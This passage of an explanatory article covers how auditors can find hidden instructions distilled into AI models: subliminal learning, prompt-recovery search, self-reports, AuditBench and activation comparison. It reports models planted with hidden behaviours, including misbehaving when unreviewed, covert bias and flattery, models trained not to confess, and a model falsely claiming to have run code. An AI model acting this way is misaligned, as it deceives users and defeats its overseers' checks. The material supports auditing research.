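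California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the least relevant of the three. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that states the model's intended uses and restrictions and summarises the risk assessments. The law doesn't require them to publish system prompts, behavioural specifications or training records. A distilled prompt would matter only if it bore on catastrophic risks, for example if the developer relied on it to make the model refuse to help with biological weapons and described it in the framework as a safeguard.

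### Proving which prompt or model answered

An auditor learns from disclosure what a company says it used. Attestation is a technical way to check what actually ran, and it would have helped with the gap in xAI's published history.

An auditor can use hashes to check whether a prompt has changed. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing even one character, such as the 3 in "30 days", produces a different code. The shop could publish the hash of its March prompt and store it with every conversation. The auditor would then compute the hash of the text the shop hands over and check that the codes match. A match shows that the text hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash, but a dishonest shop could record one prompt and run another.

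Remote attestation closes that gap with a processor that holds a secret key from its manufacturer. In outline, it works like this:

1. The server loads the software, the prompt and the weights into protected memory.
2. The processor computes hashes of what the server loaded.
3. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so that the server can't reuse an old reply.
4. The processor signs the hashes and the number with its secret key.
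5. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

To connect this to the reply about the boots, the software must also sign each answer it produces. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer and inspect the software once to check that it feeds the prompt to the model and doesn't add another. The shop could then prove that the prompt containing "14 days" was in the model's input when the customer asked, and the auditor could read the rule that applied.

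For a distilled model, the same procedure proves which weights produced the answer, so the auditor can apply the results of earlier tests. If the hash of the model the auditor tested in March matches the one signed in April, the customer was talking to that same model. A provider that replaced the weights in between would fail the check.

The hash of the weights doesn't show how they were produced. The shop could have its training computer sign a second statement linking the finished weights to the source prompt, the queries and the starting model. That would be strong evidence of what went into the training, but not of what the model learned from it. If the auditor had two models with such statements, each distilled from a prompt with a different limit, they would still have to ask both about the boots to check which limit each one applies.

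## Can the source prompt be recovered from the training data?

The source prompt can sometimes be recovered if the auditor has both the training data and the model that generated it. A developer may have lost the prompt, or refuse to show it, but still have the questions and answers generated with it. In 2026, researchers used such files to work out what a short prompt was about, though not its exact wording. This worked even when the files contained only numbers.

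Part of the online shop's prompt is easy to recover from its file, because anyone who sees English questions with French answers can guess that the prompt asked for French. Recovering a prompt is much harder when it has no visible effect on the answers.

### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described such a case in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the experiment, which goes like this:

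1. Give a model a system prompt saying that it loves owls.
2. Ask it to continue short lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Train a fresh copy of the model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt.
5. Ask the copy to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl, and the effect can be very strong. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained a student on 25,800 lists written by a cat-loving teacher, and it named the cat 87% of the time. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that this kind of training is context distillation with queries unrelated to the prompt.

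Reading the training data doesn't help recover the prompt. Asked to continue 796, 689, 494, a teacher model might answer 873, 762, 654, and nobody could find a reference to an animal in those numbers. Blank and colleagues had a language model check the lists for hidden references to cats, such as a 9 for their nine lives or the sequence 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in ASCII. Student models trained on the lists still came to prefer cats.

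A preference can be hidden in how often each number appears. In an invented example, the owl prompt raises the frequency of 087 from 1 in 1,000 to 1.2 in 1,000, so a file of 100,000 numbers would contain it about 120 times instead of 100. Chance alone moves such a count by about 10, so this shift is weak evidence by itself. But hundreds of small shifts together could be unmistakable to someone who knew how often the model writes each number without the prompt. A filter that checks one answer at a time can't catch these shifts, because the unprompted model might have given any of those answers too.

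In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much the number frequencies matter. They replaced the numbers in each answer with random draws that matched the biased teacher's frequencies, which removed any connection to the question or to neighbouring numbers. In three versions of Pythia, a small research model, 40% to 92% of the effect remained. In four OLMo models, only 5% to 36% remained, and similar changes had largely eliminated the effect in earlier work on chat models. So in some models, the order of the numbers, or their relation to the question, must transmit much of the preference.

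Traces of the prompt are harder to filter out of prose than out of numbers. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary requests, and a filter given the teacher's preference removes every answer that hints at it. Feng and colleagues report that, in later studies, people and language models could often still identify the preference by reading the remaining answers. The reasoning in Azarbal and colleagues' filtered programming answers also still mentioned the tests, which a reader could notice.

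### How numbers can carry a preference

Blank and colleagues explain the effect through the model's activations. They compared the activations of one model under the cat prompt and under a neutral prompt, at the point where it is about to answer, and averaged the difference over many questions:

v_teacher = average of [ h(cat prompt, question) − h(neutral prompt, question) ],

where h is the list of activations at one layer. The result is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers can add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It resembles the "thought vector" that Mazzawi and colleagues calculate from a prompt. They then measured what training had changed in the student, with the neutral prompt in both cases:

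v_student = average of [ h_student(neutral prompt, question) − h_original(neutral prompt, question) ].

The measure of similarity between the two vectors was their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine rose steadily while the students trained on the biased teacher's numbers, but stayed at about 0.1 in students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

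Adding the cat direction makes a model talk about cats, but it also shifts the probabilities of unrelated tokens, including numbers, in ways specific to that model. The filter removes the talk of cats but leaves the numbers generated with those shifted probabilities. The student can learn to reproduce those numbers by learning the same direction, which also gives it the preference for cats.

Two vectors can point the same way without one causing anything, so Blank and colleagues removed and added each direction to see what happened:

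| Direction | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Removed it while the prompted teacher wrote the numbers | Students acquired almost none of the preference |
| Teacher's | Added it to a model without the cat prompt, then trained students on that model's numbers | Students acquired the preference |
| Student's | Reset it to its original value in the trained student | More than half of the preference disappeared |
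| Student's | Added it to the untrained model | The model expressed the preference much more often |

Removing the direction shows that the effect largely depends on it, and adding it shows that it is largely enough to produce the effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models tested, adding the student's direction didn't produce the whole preference, and resetting that direction didn't remove the preference entirely. The researchers also chose the layer and strength separately for each test, so the results show what a well-chosen direction can do.

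The account also helps predict which preferences will transfer. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often adding the teacher's direction made an untrained Qwen model name the animal, and then trained students. The rate had a correlation of 0.75 with the students' preference for the animal. Adding the direction never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals either. Peacocks were an exception, because the direction worked well but students needed ten passes through the data instead of two to learn the preference.

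In further experiments, the researchers steered teachers with meaningless random directions. Students still learned those directions, but their preferences did not recognisably change. Training data can therefore leave a trace of the teacher in a student even when behavioural tests don't detect it.

Because the shifts in the numbers are specific to each model, the effect is much weaker between different models. Tang and colleagues counted how often a student was more likely to name the animal than every comparable student trained on unbiased numbers. When Pythia teachers and students were the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and a different order of original training texts, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical gain of less than one point. A few of those gains were large, up to 61 points.

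### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Researchers disagreed for much of 2026 about when subliminal learning happens. Blank and colleagues saw it only when they trained LoRA adapters with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Plain gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Adam, the usual adaptive optimiser, also divides by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If two weights have gradients of 100 and 0.1, SGD changes the first a thousand times as much as the second, while Adam changes both about equally.

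Blank and colleagues found that the gradients from the teacher's numbers contain a small, consistent component along the teacher's direction. Under SGD, a few LoRA weights with very large gradients overwhelmed this component. Students trained with SGD fitted the numbers about as well but didn't acquire the preference.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of the LoRA adapter, which limits how many independent directions training can change in each weight matrix. The effect was weak at very low ranks and at high ranks, and peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA. They did get the effect with SGD, which Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce.

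In November 2026, Feng and colleagues traced the peak to the learning rate, the overall size of the training steps. Nief and colleagues had used one rate for every rank, but low ranks need a much higher rate. With the best rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. Training all the weights on 25,800 lists still produced almost no effect, but training them on 500,000 lists did produce one. SGD also produced the effect with 100,000 different lists, but not with 10,000 lists repeated 30 times.

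Feng and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on regularisation, meaning anything that limits how freely training can change the model. A student with many free weights and few examples can memorise the lists. Having fewer free weights or more examples makes memorising harder, so a simple change, such as a fondness for cats, becomes the easier way to fit the data. When they penalised large weight changes in a rank-256 adapter, it acquired the preference about as strongly as an unpenalised rank-8 adapter, which supports this explanation. They reported each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, so their figures show what is possible rather than what a developer would usually get.

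Tang and colleagues also produced the effect in a small model by training all the weights with SGD. The claim in the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is therefore wrong, since the effect needs neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser. But their finding that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt still holds. They trained a student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. The student named the wolf in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same system prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen. Feng and colleagues always used the same system prompt in training and testing, so their results are not evidence for or against this finding.

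An auditor could check a suspicious file by training a student on it and asking the student questions. With Feng and colleagues' 25,800 lists, cats would appear in 87% of the student's answers if the auditor trained a rank-1 adapter, but in only 3% if the auditor trained all the weights. Even the rank-1 student might seem normal if the auditor changed the system prompt before asking.

### Why the data point to the prompt

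Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the original model's weights fixed and searching for the system prompt that would make the model most likely to write the file. In theory, this search finds the source prompt.

Call the source prompt s\* and a candidate prompt s. For each question x, the developer sampled an answer y from the model with s\* in place. The loss of the candidate is

L(s) = average of −log p(y | x, s).

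Adding and subtracting log p(y | x, s\*) splits this into two parts:

L(s) = average of −log p(y | x, s\*) + average of log [ p(y | x, s\*) / p(y | x, s) ].

The left term is the entropy of the prompted model's answers, which measures how unpredictable they are. It is the same for every candidate. The right term is the KL divergence between the model with the source prompt and the model with the candidate. It is never negative, and it is zero when the candidate is the source prompt, so no other prompt can have a lower expected loss.

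The earlier example with "Bonjour" and "Hello" as the only possible openings shows how this works. The last candidate is an invented, stricter prompt:

| Candidate prompt | Probability of "Bonjour" | Loss | KL part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source prompt | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0 |
| No prompt | 0.20 | 1.471 | 1.146 |
| "French only, without exception" | 0.99 | 0.470 | 0.145 |

The stricter prompt produces more French but fits the training data worse, because it makes the occasional "Hello" too improbable. The search therefore finds the prompt that best matches the data, even when another prompt would produce more of the behaviour.

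Hu and colleagues also argue that the source prompt is the only one with the lowest loss. They build on a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost never put a model in exactly the same internal state, and extend it to the model's output probabilities. The whole argument rests on several assumptions:

- The auditor searches with the same weights that wrote the answers.
- The loss is an average over unlimited data.
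- The developer sampled from the model's full probabilities and kept every answer.
- The model's weights started as random draws from a continuous distribution, went through a finite number of training steps, and use smooth functions and exact arithmetic.

Real files break some of these assumptions. Hu and colleagues generated their own data from Qwen with its default settings, which allow only the 20 most likely tokens at each step and penalise repetition. They then discarded badly formatted answers. Computers also store weights with limited precision.

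Even when the assumptions hold, the training data may not be enough to identify a single prompt. Suppose a rival prompt has a KL divergence of 0.001 nats per answer from the source prompt. Over 10,000 answers that adds up to about 10 nats, which typically makes the file about 22,000 times as probable under the source prompt. If the divergence is only 0.000001 nats per answer, the total is 0.01, and the file is about equally probable under both. "Refuse refunds after 30 days" and "Refuse refunds after thirty days" may be that close, which hardly matters because they mean the same thing. But if the questions are all about shoe sizes, "30 days" and "60 days" may be just as close, even though they set different refund policies.

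### Searching for the prompt

Nobody can try every possible text, so Hu and colleagues developed an approximate method called SALVE, short for Search-Aided Latent Verbalization. It has three stages:

1. **Train a soft prompt.** Put 128 adjustable lists of numbers where the system prompt would normally go. Keep the model's weights fixed and adjust these numbers until the answers in the file become as probable as possible.
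2. **Ask the model to put it into words.** With the soft prompt in place, tell the model to repeat its system prompt.
3. **Build the text one sentence at a time.** Collect many possible opening sentences, try each as an ordinary system prompt, and measure the loss on 256 examples from the file. Keep the four best, generate 16 continuations of each, and score all 64 again. After 12 rounds, return the text with the lowest loss.

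The scoring is essential because the model's own description is unreliable. The model often gives a generic one like "You are a helpful assistant", or repeats the user's request. Scoring eliminates a bad description when other candidates make the answers in the file more probable.

The researchers tested SALVE on lists of numbers from Qwen teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. They also tried eight earlier methods. LARGO, the closest to SALVE, also trains a soft prompt and asks the model to describe it, but doesn't search sentence by sentence. GCG and GBDA use gradients to look for a string of tokens that fits the data. OPRO uses another language model, here GPT-5.4-mini, to read examples from the file and propose prompts. The table gives the loss on 500 answers held back from the search, and how often the model named the animal when given the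 recovered prompt.

| Prompt | Held-out loss | Runs in which the prompt names the animal | Answers naming the animal, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source prompt | 0.410 | | 98 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88 |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7 |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9 |
| No prompt | 0.523 | | 4 |

The other four methods never named the animal either. SALVE closed about three quarters of the gap in loss between no prompt and the source prompt. GBDA closed more than 60% of it with gibberish, so a low loss alone doesn't mean the text makes sense.

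The recovered prompts get the subject right but add details that aren't in the source prompt. The source prompt for the cat data consists of four short sentences about loving cats. SALVE's best version describes an enthusiastic, knowledgeable assistant with "a profound love for cats", although the source prompt doesn't require knowledge. LARGO's best attempt at the owl data describes a fan of "Bumblebee like birds". OPRO returned sensible descriptions of the task, such as a solver of number puzzles, which a person reading the file would probably also write.

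OPRO did much better when the prompt had a visible effect. In another test, the source prompt limited the teacher to numbers made of the digits 6 and 7, and OPRO found this rule in all five runs. An auditor of the shop's file could therefore use an ordinary language model to find "answer in French" and use SALVE only for instructions that can't be found by reading the file.

SALVE also named the preferred animal from data that had almost no effect on two Llama models when they were trained in the usual way on numbers from their own biased copies. Hu and colleagues suspected that the training was failing to pick up what was in the data. The Llama students did acquire the preference when the researchers either added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt or trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors, so an unaffected student is weak evidence that a file is harmless.

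### Mixed data, steered teachers and selected answers

A real training file usually combines several sources. To imitate this, Hu and colleagues replaced part of each set of 10,000 lists with random numbers or with numbers from an unbiased teacher. As the biased share grew, SALVE began to name the animal at about the point where students began to prefer it. This is useful for screening, but the rest of each test file was also numbers, and a developer's mixture would be far more varied.

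SALVE did much worse when the teacher had no source prompt. The researchers instead gave each teacher a preference for an animal by adding a steering vector to its activations. Across nine animals and three models, SALVE named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, the search found a prompt naming the animal but returned one that fitted the data better. The successful prompts were also much stranger than before. One, for a teacher steered towards wolves, is a request for ancient poetry followed by the word "howling" repeated many times. A steering vector can change a model in ways that no short text describes, so the best-fitting text may not mention the animal.

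A developer can even put a prompt's effect into a file without having a model write anything. Logit-linear selection starts from an existing collection of questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and keeps the pairs that a chosen system prompt would favour. The score of a pair is

[ log p(preferred, with prompt) − log p(rejected, with prompt) ] − [ log p(preferred) − log p(rejected) ].

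If the model assigns the preferred answer twice the probability of the rejected one without the prompt and six times the probability with it, the score is ln 6 − ln 2, or about 1.1. Hu and colleagues scored 740,000 pairs using a prompt that told the model to constantly agree with the user, and kept the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs. All five models they trained on these pairs became more sycophantic. When they repeated the process with a prompt describing an evil AI that wants humans to suffer, the models gave more harmful answers.

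They then ran SALVE on the selected pairs and had Claude Sonnet 5 read each recovered prompt and make five guesses about what the training would do. At least one guess was right 65% of the time for sycophancy and 75% for the evil AI. On randomly chosen pairs, the success rate was almost always near zero. In one exception, SALVE returned an empty prompt and Claude still guessed sycophancy in four of ten attempts. Sycophancy is a common fault in language models, so an auditor should give that guess less weight than a more unusual one.

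This kind of search might also reveal an unwritten filter on a prompted model's answers, such as the shop manager's dislike of bluntness, but Hu and colleagues didn't test data shaped by both a source prompt and such a filter.

### What an auditor would need

The auditor needs the questions and answers, the weights of the model that wrote them, and computing power. Computing power is the easiest of the three to get for a model with 7 billion weights, where each SALVE run took about 1.5 hours on one data-centre graphics card. The largest model tested had 31 billion weights, and the leading commercial models are presumably much bigger. Their weights are also private, so in practice only the developer, or an auditor with white-box access, could run the search. An outsider who can only question the finished model needs other tools.

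The answers must also come from the prompted model, but in on-policy distillation the student writes them. Tang and colleagues showed that preferences transfer this way too, using teachers that had acquired theirs through training. They screened the students' text for the animal's name and related words, but the students still acquired the preference from the teacher's probabilities. The identifiability argument therefore doesn't apply directly to a saved file of such text. The auditor would also need the teacher's probabilities, and if the developer didn't log them, recomputing them requires the missing prompt.

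Nobody has shown that the method works on long prompts with many rules. The animal prompts were about 30 tokens long and had a single theme. SALVE can return at most 256 tokens, while the shop's prompt has grown to 2,000. Hu and colleagues warn that a recovered prompt may reflect only the most noticeable effects of the data. For the shop, that would be the use of French, which affects every answer. If 1% of the questions concern late refunds, the 256 examples that SALVE uses for scoring would include only two or three of them, so adding a sentence about refunds to the recovered prompt would hardly lower the loss. Hu and colleagues suggest dividing a file into parts and recovering a prompt for each. An auditor could run the search on the refund questions alone, but would first have to suspect that refunds matter.

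The researchers also built every file to contain a hidden effect, and nobody was trying to defeat the search. A developer who wanted to hide a prompt could, for example, have a different model rewrite the answers, which would break the assumption that the auditor's model wrote them.

Checking a prompt should be much easier than finding one, because it needs no search. Suppose the shop hands over a source prompt with a 30-day limit, and the auditor suspects that the prompt actually used had a 60-day limit. The auditor can give the original model each version and compute how probable the answers in the file are under it. If the file includes a refusal to refund boots bought six weeks ago, that answer should be far more probable under the 30-day version. Hu and colleagues didn't test this check, but it follows from their argument. It can fail if the file contains no purchase between 30 and 60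 days old, because both versions would then fit the answers about equally well.

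## What can be established from the finished model?

An auditor who has neither the source prompt nor the training file can still examine the model. Anyone who can talk to the model can test it and ask it about its own behaviour. An auditor with the weights can also read the model's activations or train it further. If they also have a copy from before the distillation, they can compare the two to look for what changed. They can't use SALVE, the method that searches for a source prompt, because it needs the training file.

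### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the auditor puts 3,000 customer questions to the online shop's assistant, and it never promises a refund that it shouldn't. If each answer has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of getting through n independent questions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3 / n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 3,000 tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The earlier limit of 1% from 300 questions comes from the same rule.

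The limit on the failure rate holds only if the tests are independent and the auditor recognises every failure. If the 3,000 questions are 100 questions in 30 wordings each, they may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, which would raise the limit to about 3%. If the program that checks the answers misses half of the bad ones, the limit doubles.

More importantly, the limit applies only to the mixture of questions the auditor drew from. If 1% of customers ask about late refunds, a random sample of 3,000 questions includes about 30 on that subject. Finding no failures in those 30 only puts the failure rate for late refunds below about 10%. The auditor can write more questions about refunds, but the rule gives no limit for a behaviour triggered by something that never came up in the tests.

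In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five small models that misbehave only when the system prompt says that nobody reviews their answers. One, for example, then stops warning users about obvious dangers in their plans. The researchers tried ten known ways of drawing out hidden behaviour and collected 100 answers with each, or 1,000 per model. The five models showed their bad behaviour no more often than matched models that didn't have it, although the trigger was an ordinary sentence that an operator might well write.

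### Asking the model about itself

The auditor could also ask the model what it has learned to do. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found that the answers can contain real information. They trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which made the models harmful in general. They then trained the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers were and had the models rate themselves on scales such as honest or dishonest. These are the averages for the trivia models, with 1 as the most harmful. The first column covers the models before any of this training.

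| | Original | After wrong answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Self-rating | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

Across 15 models, self-ratings correlated with measured harmfulness at 0.79. In the last column, however, the self-ratings returned most of the way to normal, while the answers of the two smaller models remained quite harmful. The two rows aren't strictly comparable, because the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten answers to each question. Even so, an auditor who relied on the self-ratings would have cleared these models too early.

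In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) gave 12 models the harder task of predicting how often they would behave in a certain way in different situations. For example, the models predicted, for each of many school and university subjects, how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Blandfort and Pawar then compared the predictions with the models' measured behaviour on nine sets of tests.

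| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

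Models therefore described themselves no more accurately than they described AI in general, and the larger, newer models showed no clear advantage. Their self-descriptions were also flattering. Given only a description, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. One Llama model wrongly predicted that it would never give in to objections in any subject.

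The results conflict less than they seem to. Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model after training had changed its whole character, and a rough self-rating was enough to detect the change. Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a given model would misbehave, which is closer to what the shop's auditor needs to know. But they mostly tested ordinary models rather than models with a newly trained habit, so a model might report a distilled rule more easily than the tendencies they measured.

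Training can improve self-prediction. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. But when Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the models partly described what they used to do.

### The document that Claude could recite

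Sometimes a model produces the text of its instructions. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a document of about 14,000 tokens describing Claude's values and character. The document wasn't in the system prompt. Weiss first suspected that the model had made it up, as earlier Claude models had often done with parts of their system prompts (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*).

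The text was credible because Weiss generated it ten times with no difference except one missing parenthesis, and because other users got passages with identical wording, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'*. A model that samples its words with some randomness would almost never repeat an invented text of that length. Even if it gave each token of the first version a probability of 99.9%, the chance of repeating all 14,000 would be less than one in a million. If the randomness was turned off, Weiss's ten matching copies are much weaker evidence, and the matches from other people's conversations matter more.

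If a model repeatedly produces the same text, that shows only that it has a fixed text available, not who wrote the text or whether Anthropic deliberately trained the model on it. Outsiders also couldn't rule out that the text came from an unpublished part of the model's input. Only Anthropic had the records to settle these questions, and Willison didn't report the story until Anthropic had settled them. On 2 December, Amanda Askell of Anthropic, first author of the 2021 paper that introduced context distillation, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document". She said that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, and that most of the circulating copies were faithful but not perfect.

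Anthropic published the full document, which it calls a constitution, on 21 January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) notes that it is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of Opus 4.5's published system prompt. Askell had said that the document was still changing, so where the published version differs from Weiss's copy, readers can't tell whether the model reproduced the text incorrectly or Anthropic revised it.

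Claude's training differed from ordinary context distillation, so the case doesn't show that an auditor can recover a distilled prompt by getting the model to recite it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude generates several kinds of training data from the constitution, including data that helps it learn the document itself. Training on a text makes a model better at producing it, as in the 2021 counting example. But a distilled student learns from answers and may never have seen the wording of its source prompt.

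Reciting a rule is poor evidence of following it. A model trained on a shop's staff handbook might quote the 30-day refund limit perfectly and still promise a refund after six weeks, while a distilled model might apply the limit without being able to state it. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution, so auditors have to test behaviour to find out whether the training works. They can use the published text as a standard for those tests, at least for the models it covers. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) applies to the company's mainline, general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

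### Investigating with better tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much more an investigator can find out about a model when not limited to talking with it. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

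Half of the models learned their behaviour through a method very close to context distillation. The researchers gave a Claude model a system prompt describing the behaviour and collected 3,000 conversations designed to bring it out. They mixed these with 3,000 ordinary conversations and trained Llama on the answers. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the behaviour had supposedly appeared. The researchers then trained all 56 models not to confess. In the milder version, the models trained on answers with the confessions removed. The stronger version also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

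The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model working on its own. It questioned each Llama model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows the average success rate over all 56 models when the investigator could converse with the model and use one other tool.

| Added tool | Success, % |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
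| Have the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0 |
| Have the model write many users' messages | 53.2 |
| Write the first words of many answers for the model | 51.6 |
| Read transcripts from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9 |
| Push the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools don't read the weights, but they need more control over the model's input than most developers offer customers. They outperformed plain conversation only when a second model supplied varied inputs, up to 100 at a time, and not when the investigator had to write each input itself. The investigator never tried having the audited model continue raw text in two thirds of the investigations where it could.

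One success shows how such a tool can reveal the training data. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. When the investigator had one of them write users' messages, the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. This worked even on a model that had trained only on the assistant's side of its conversations. The shop's model might similarly invent customers with six-week-old boots.

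The results by training method are discouraging for anyone auditing a distilled prompt. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from a prompted model's conversations and had the stronger training. On this second group, the investigator did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with conversation alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

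A shop would have little reason to train its assistant to hide a refund rule, so its model should be easier to audit than these models, which were trained not to confess. But most of the models that had learned from conversations didn't reliably confess even before that training, so a distilled model's failure to describe its instructions doesn't show that it was trained to hide them.

Tools that read or change activations helped mainly with the document-trained models. One of them, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into features that people can label. It picked up features related to AI regulation in a model biased against such laws, and the investigator found the bias in 8 of 16 attempts instead of 1. Pushing the model towards honesty did harm because the model then often reported faults it didn't have. The particular version of the tool may have been the problem. *Activation Steering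 for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of 83% to 91% for an improved version on the document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% for the original.

All of these rates come from lenient scoring, because the investigator isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses. If a real auditor reported ten suspicions and at most one was correct, the developer would have a lot of checking to do.

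### Training a few weights to test a suspicion

An auditor who already suspects a behaviour can check how easily the model learns it. Kane and colleagues' method, limited-parameter fine-tuning, trains the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but lets the training change only a random share of the available weights, typically 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should need only a small change to show it everywhere, so it should learn more easily than a model without the behaviour.

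The measure is

R = score after training a share of the weights / score after training all of them,

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behaviour afterwards. Suppose the auditor suspects that the shop's assistant avoids mentioning customers' legal right to return faulty goods. If full training brings the score to 80 and training 10% of the weights brings it to 60, R is 0.75. If a comparison model reaches only 8 out of 80, its R is 0.1, and the auditor has some evidence for the suspicion.

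The ten earlier attacks had missed five of the models, and the method distinguished all five from their matched controls. It also worked on seven smaller AuditBench models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The examples didn't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For a model biased against AI laws, the examples were answers that dismissed a company's internal safety checks.

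Another test used behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier, very large search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, claim to have run code when it hasn't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights in training, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. This is better evidence for use on real products than tests on any number of planted behaviours, although it comes from only one model and three behaviours.

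Kane and colleagues didn't measure how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. They chose the seven AuditBench models partly because those models showed their behaviours clearly. The best share of weights was 3% to 10% for most of the behaviours in the five small models, but 10% to 50% for leaving tasks unfinished. An auditor who tries several shares could end up picking the one that confirms the suspicion. Because related examples are enough, a high R may also come from a harmless behaviour related to the suspected one. For example, a model that correctly refuses late refunds might quickly learn to refuse valid ones.

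The method needs access to the weights, or to a fine-tuning service that can restrict which weights change. It can't reveal what triggers the behaviour or find a behaviour that the auditor hasn't thought of.

### Comparing the model with its earlier version

With the weights from before the distillation, an auditor can look for changes without a particular suspicion. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on the first few words of 10,000 unrelated web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated

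δ = activations after training − activations before training

at the model's middle layer, and averaged the result over all the texts. If training had no effect on how the model processes ordinary text, δ would be close to zero.

They translated δ into the words that the model associates with it. They also used an enlarged δ as a steering vector while the model answered everyday requests, which exaggerates whatever the training changed. They tried both methods on a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, as in the subliminal learning experiments. The translated words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model started writing about cat coffee. An auditor who has both sets of weights can therefore easily find a preference that nobody could read in the numbers.

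The researchers gave these activation results to GPT-5 and had it work out the purpose of the training for 33 models. With up to five questions to each model, it identified the general purpose for 91% of them. Without the activation results, it identified 39%, even with 50 questions. It was less successful with details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models, compared with 1% from conversation alone.

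This works best when the training was narrow. If every training example is about cake, the model can lower its loss by becoming slightly more likely to talk about cake in every context, and that constant shift shows up as δ. When the researchers mixed in unrelated text, even one part to ten, the traces became much weaker. With equal parts, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

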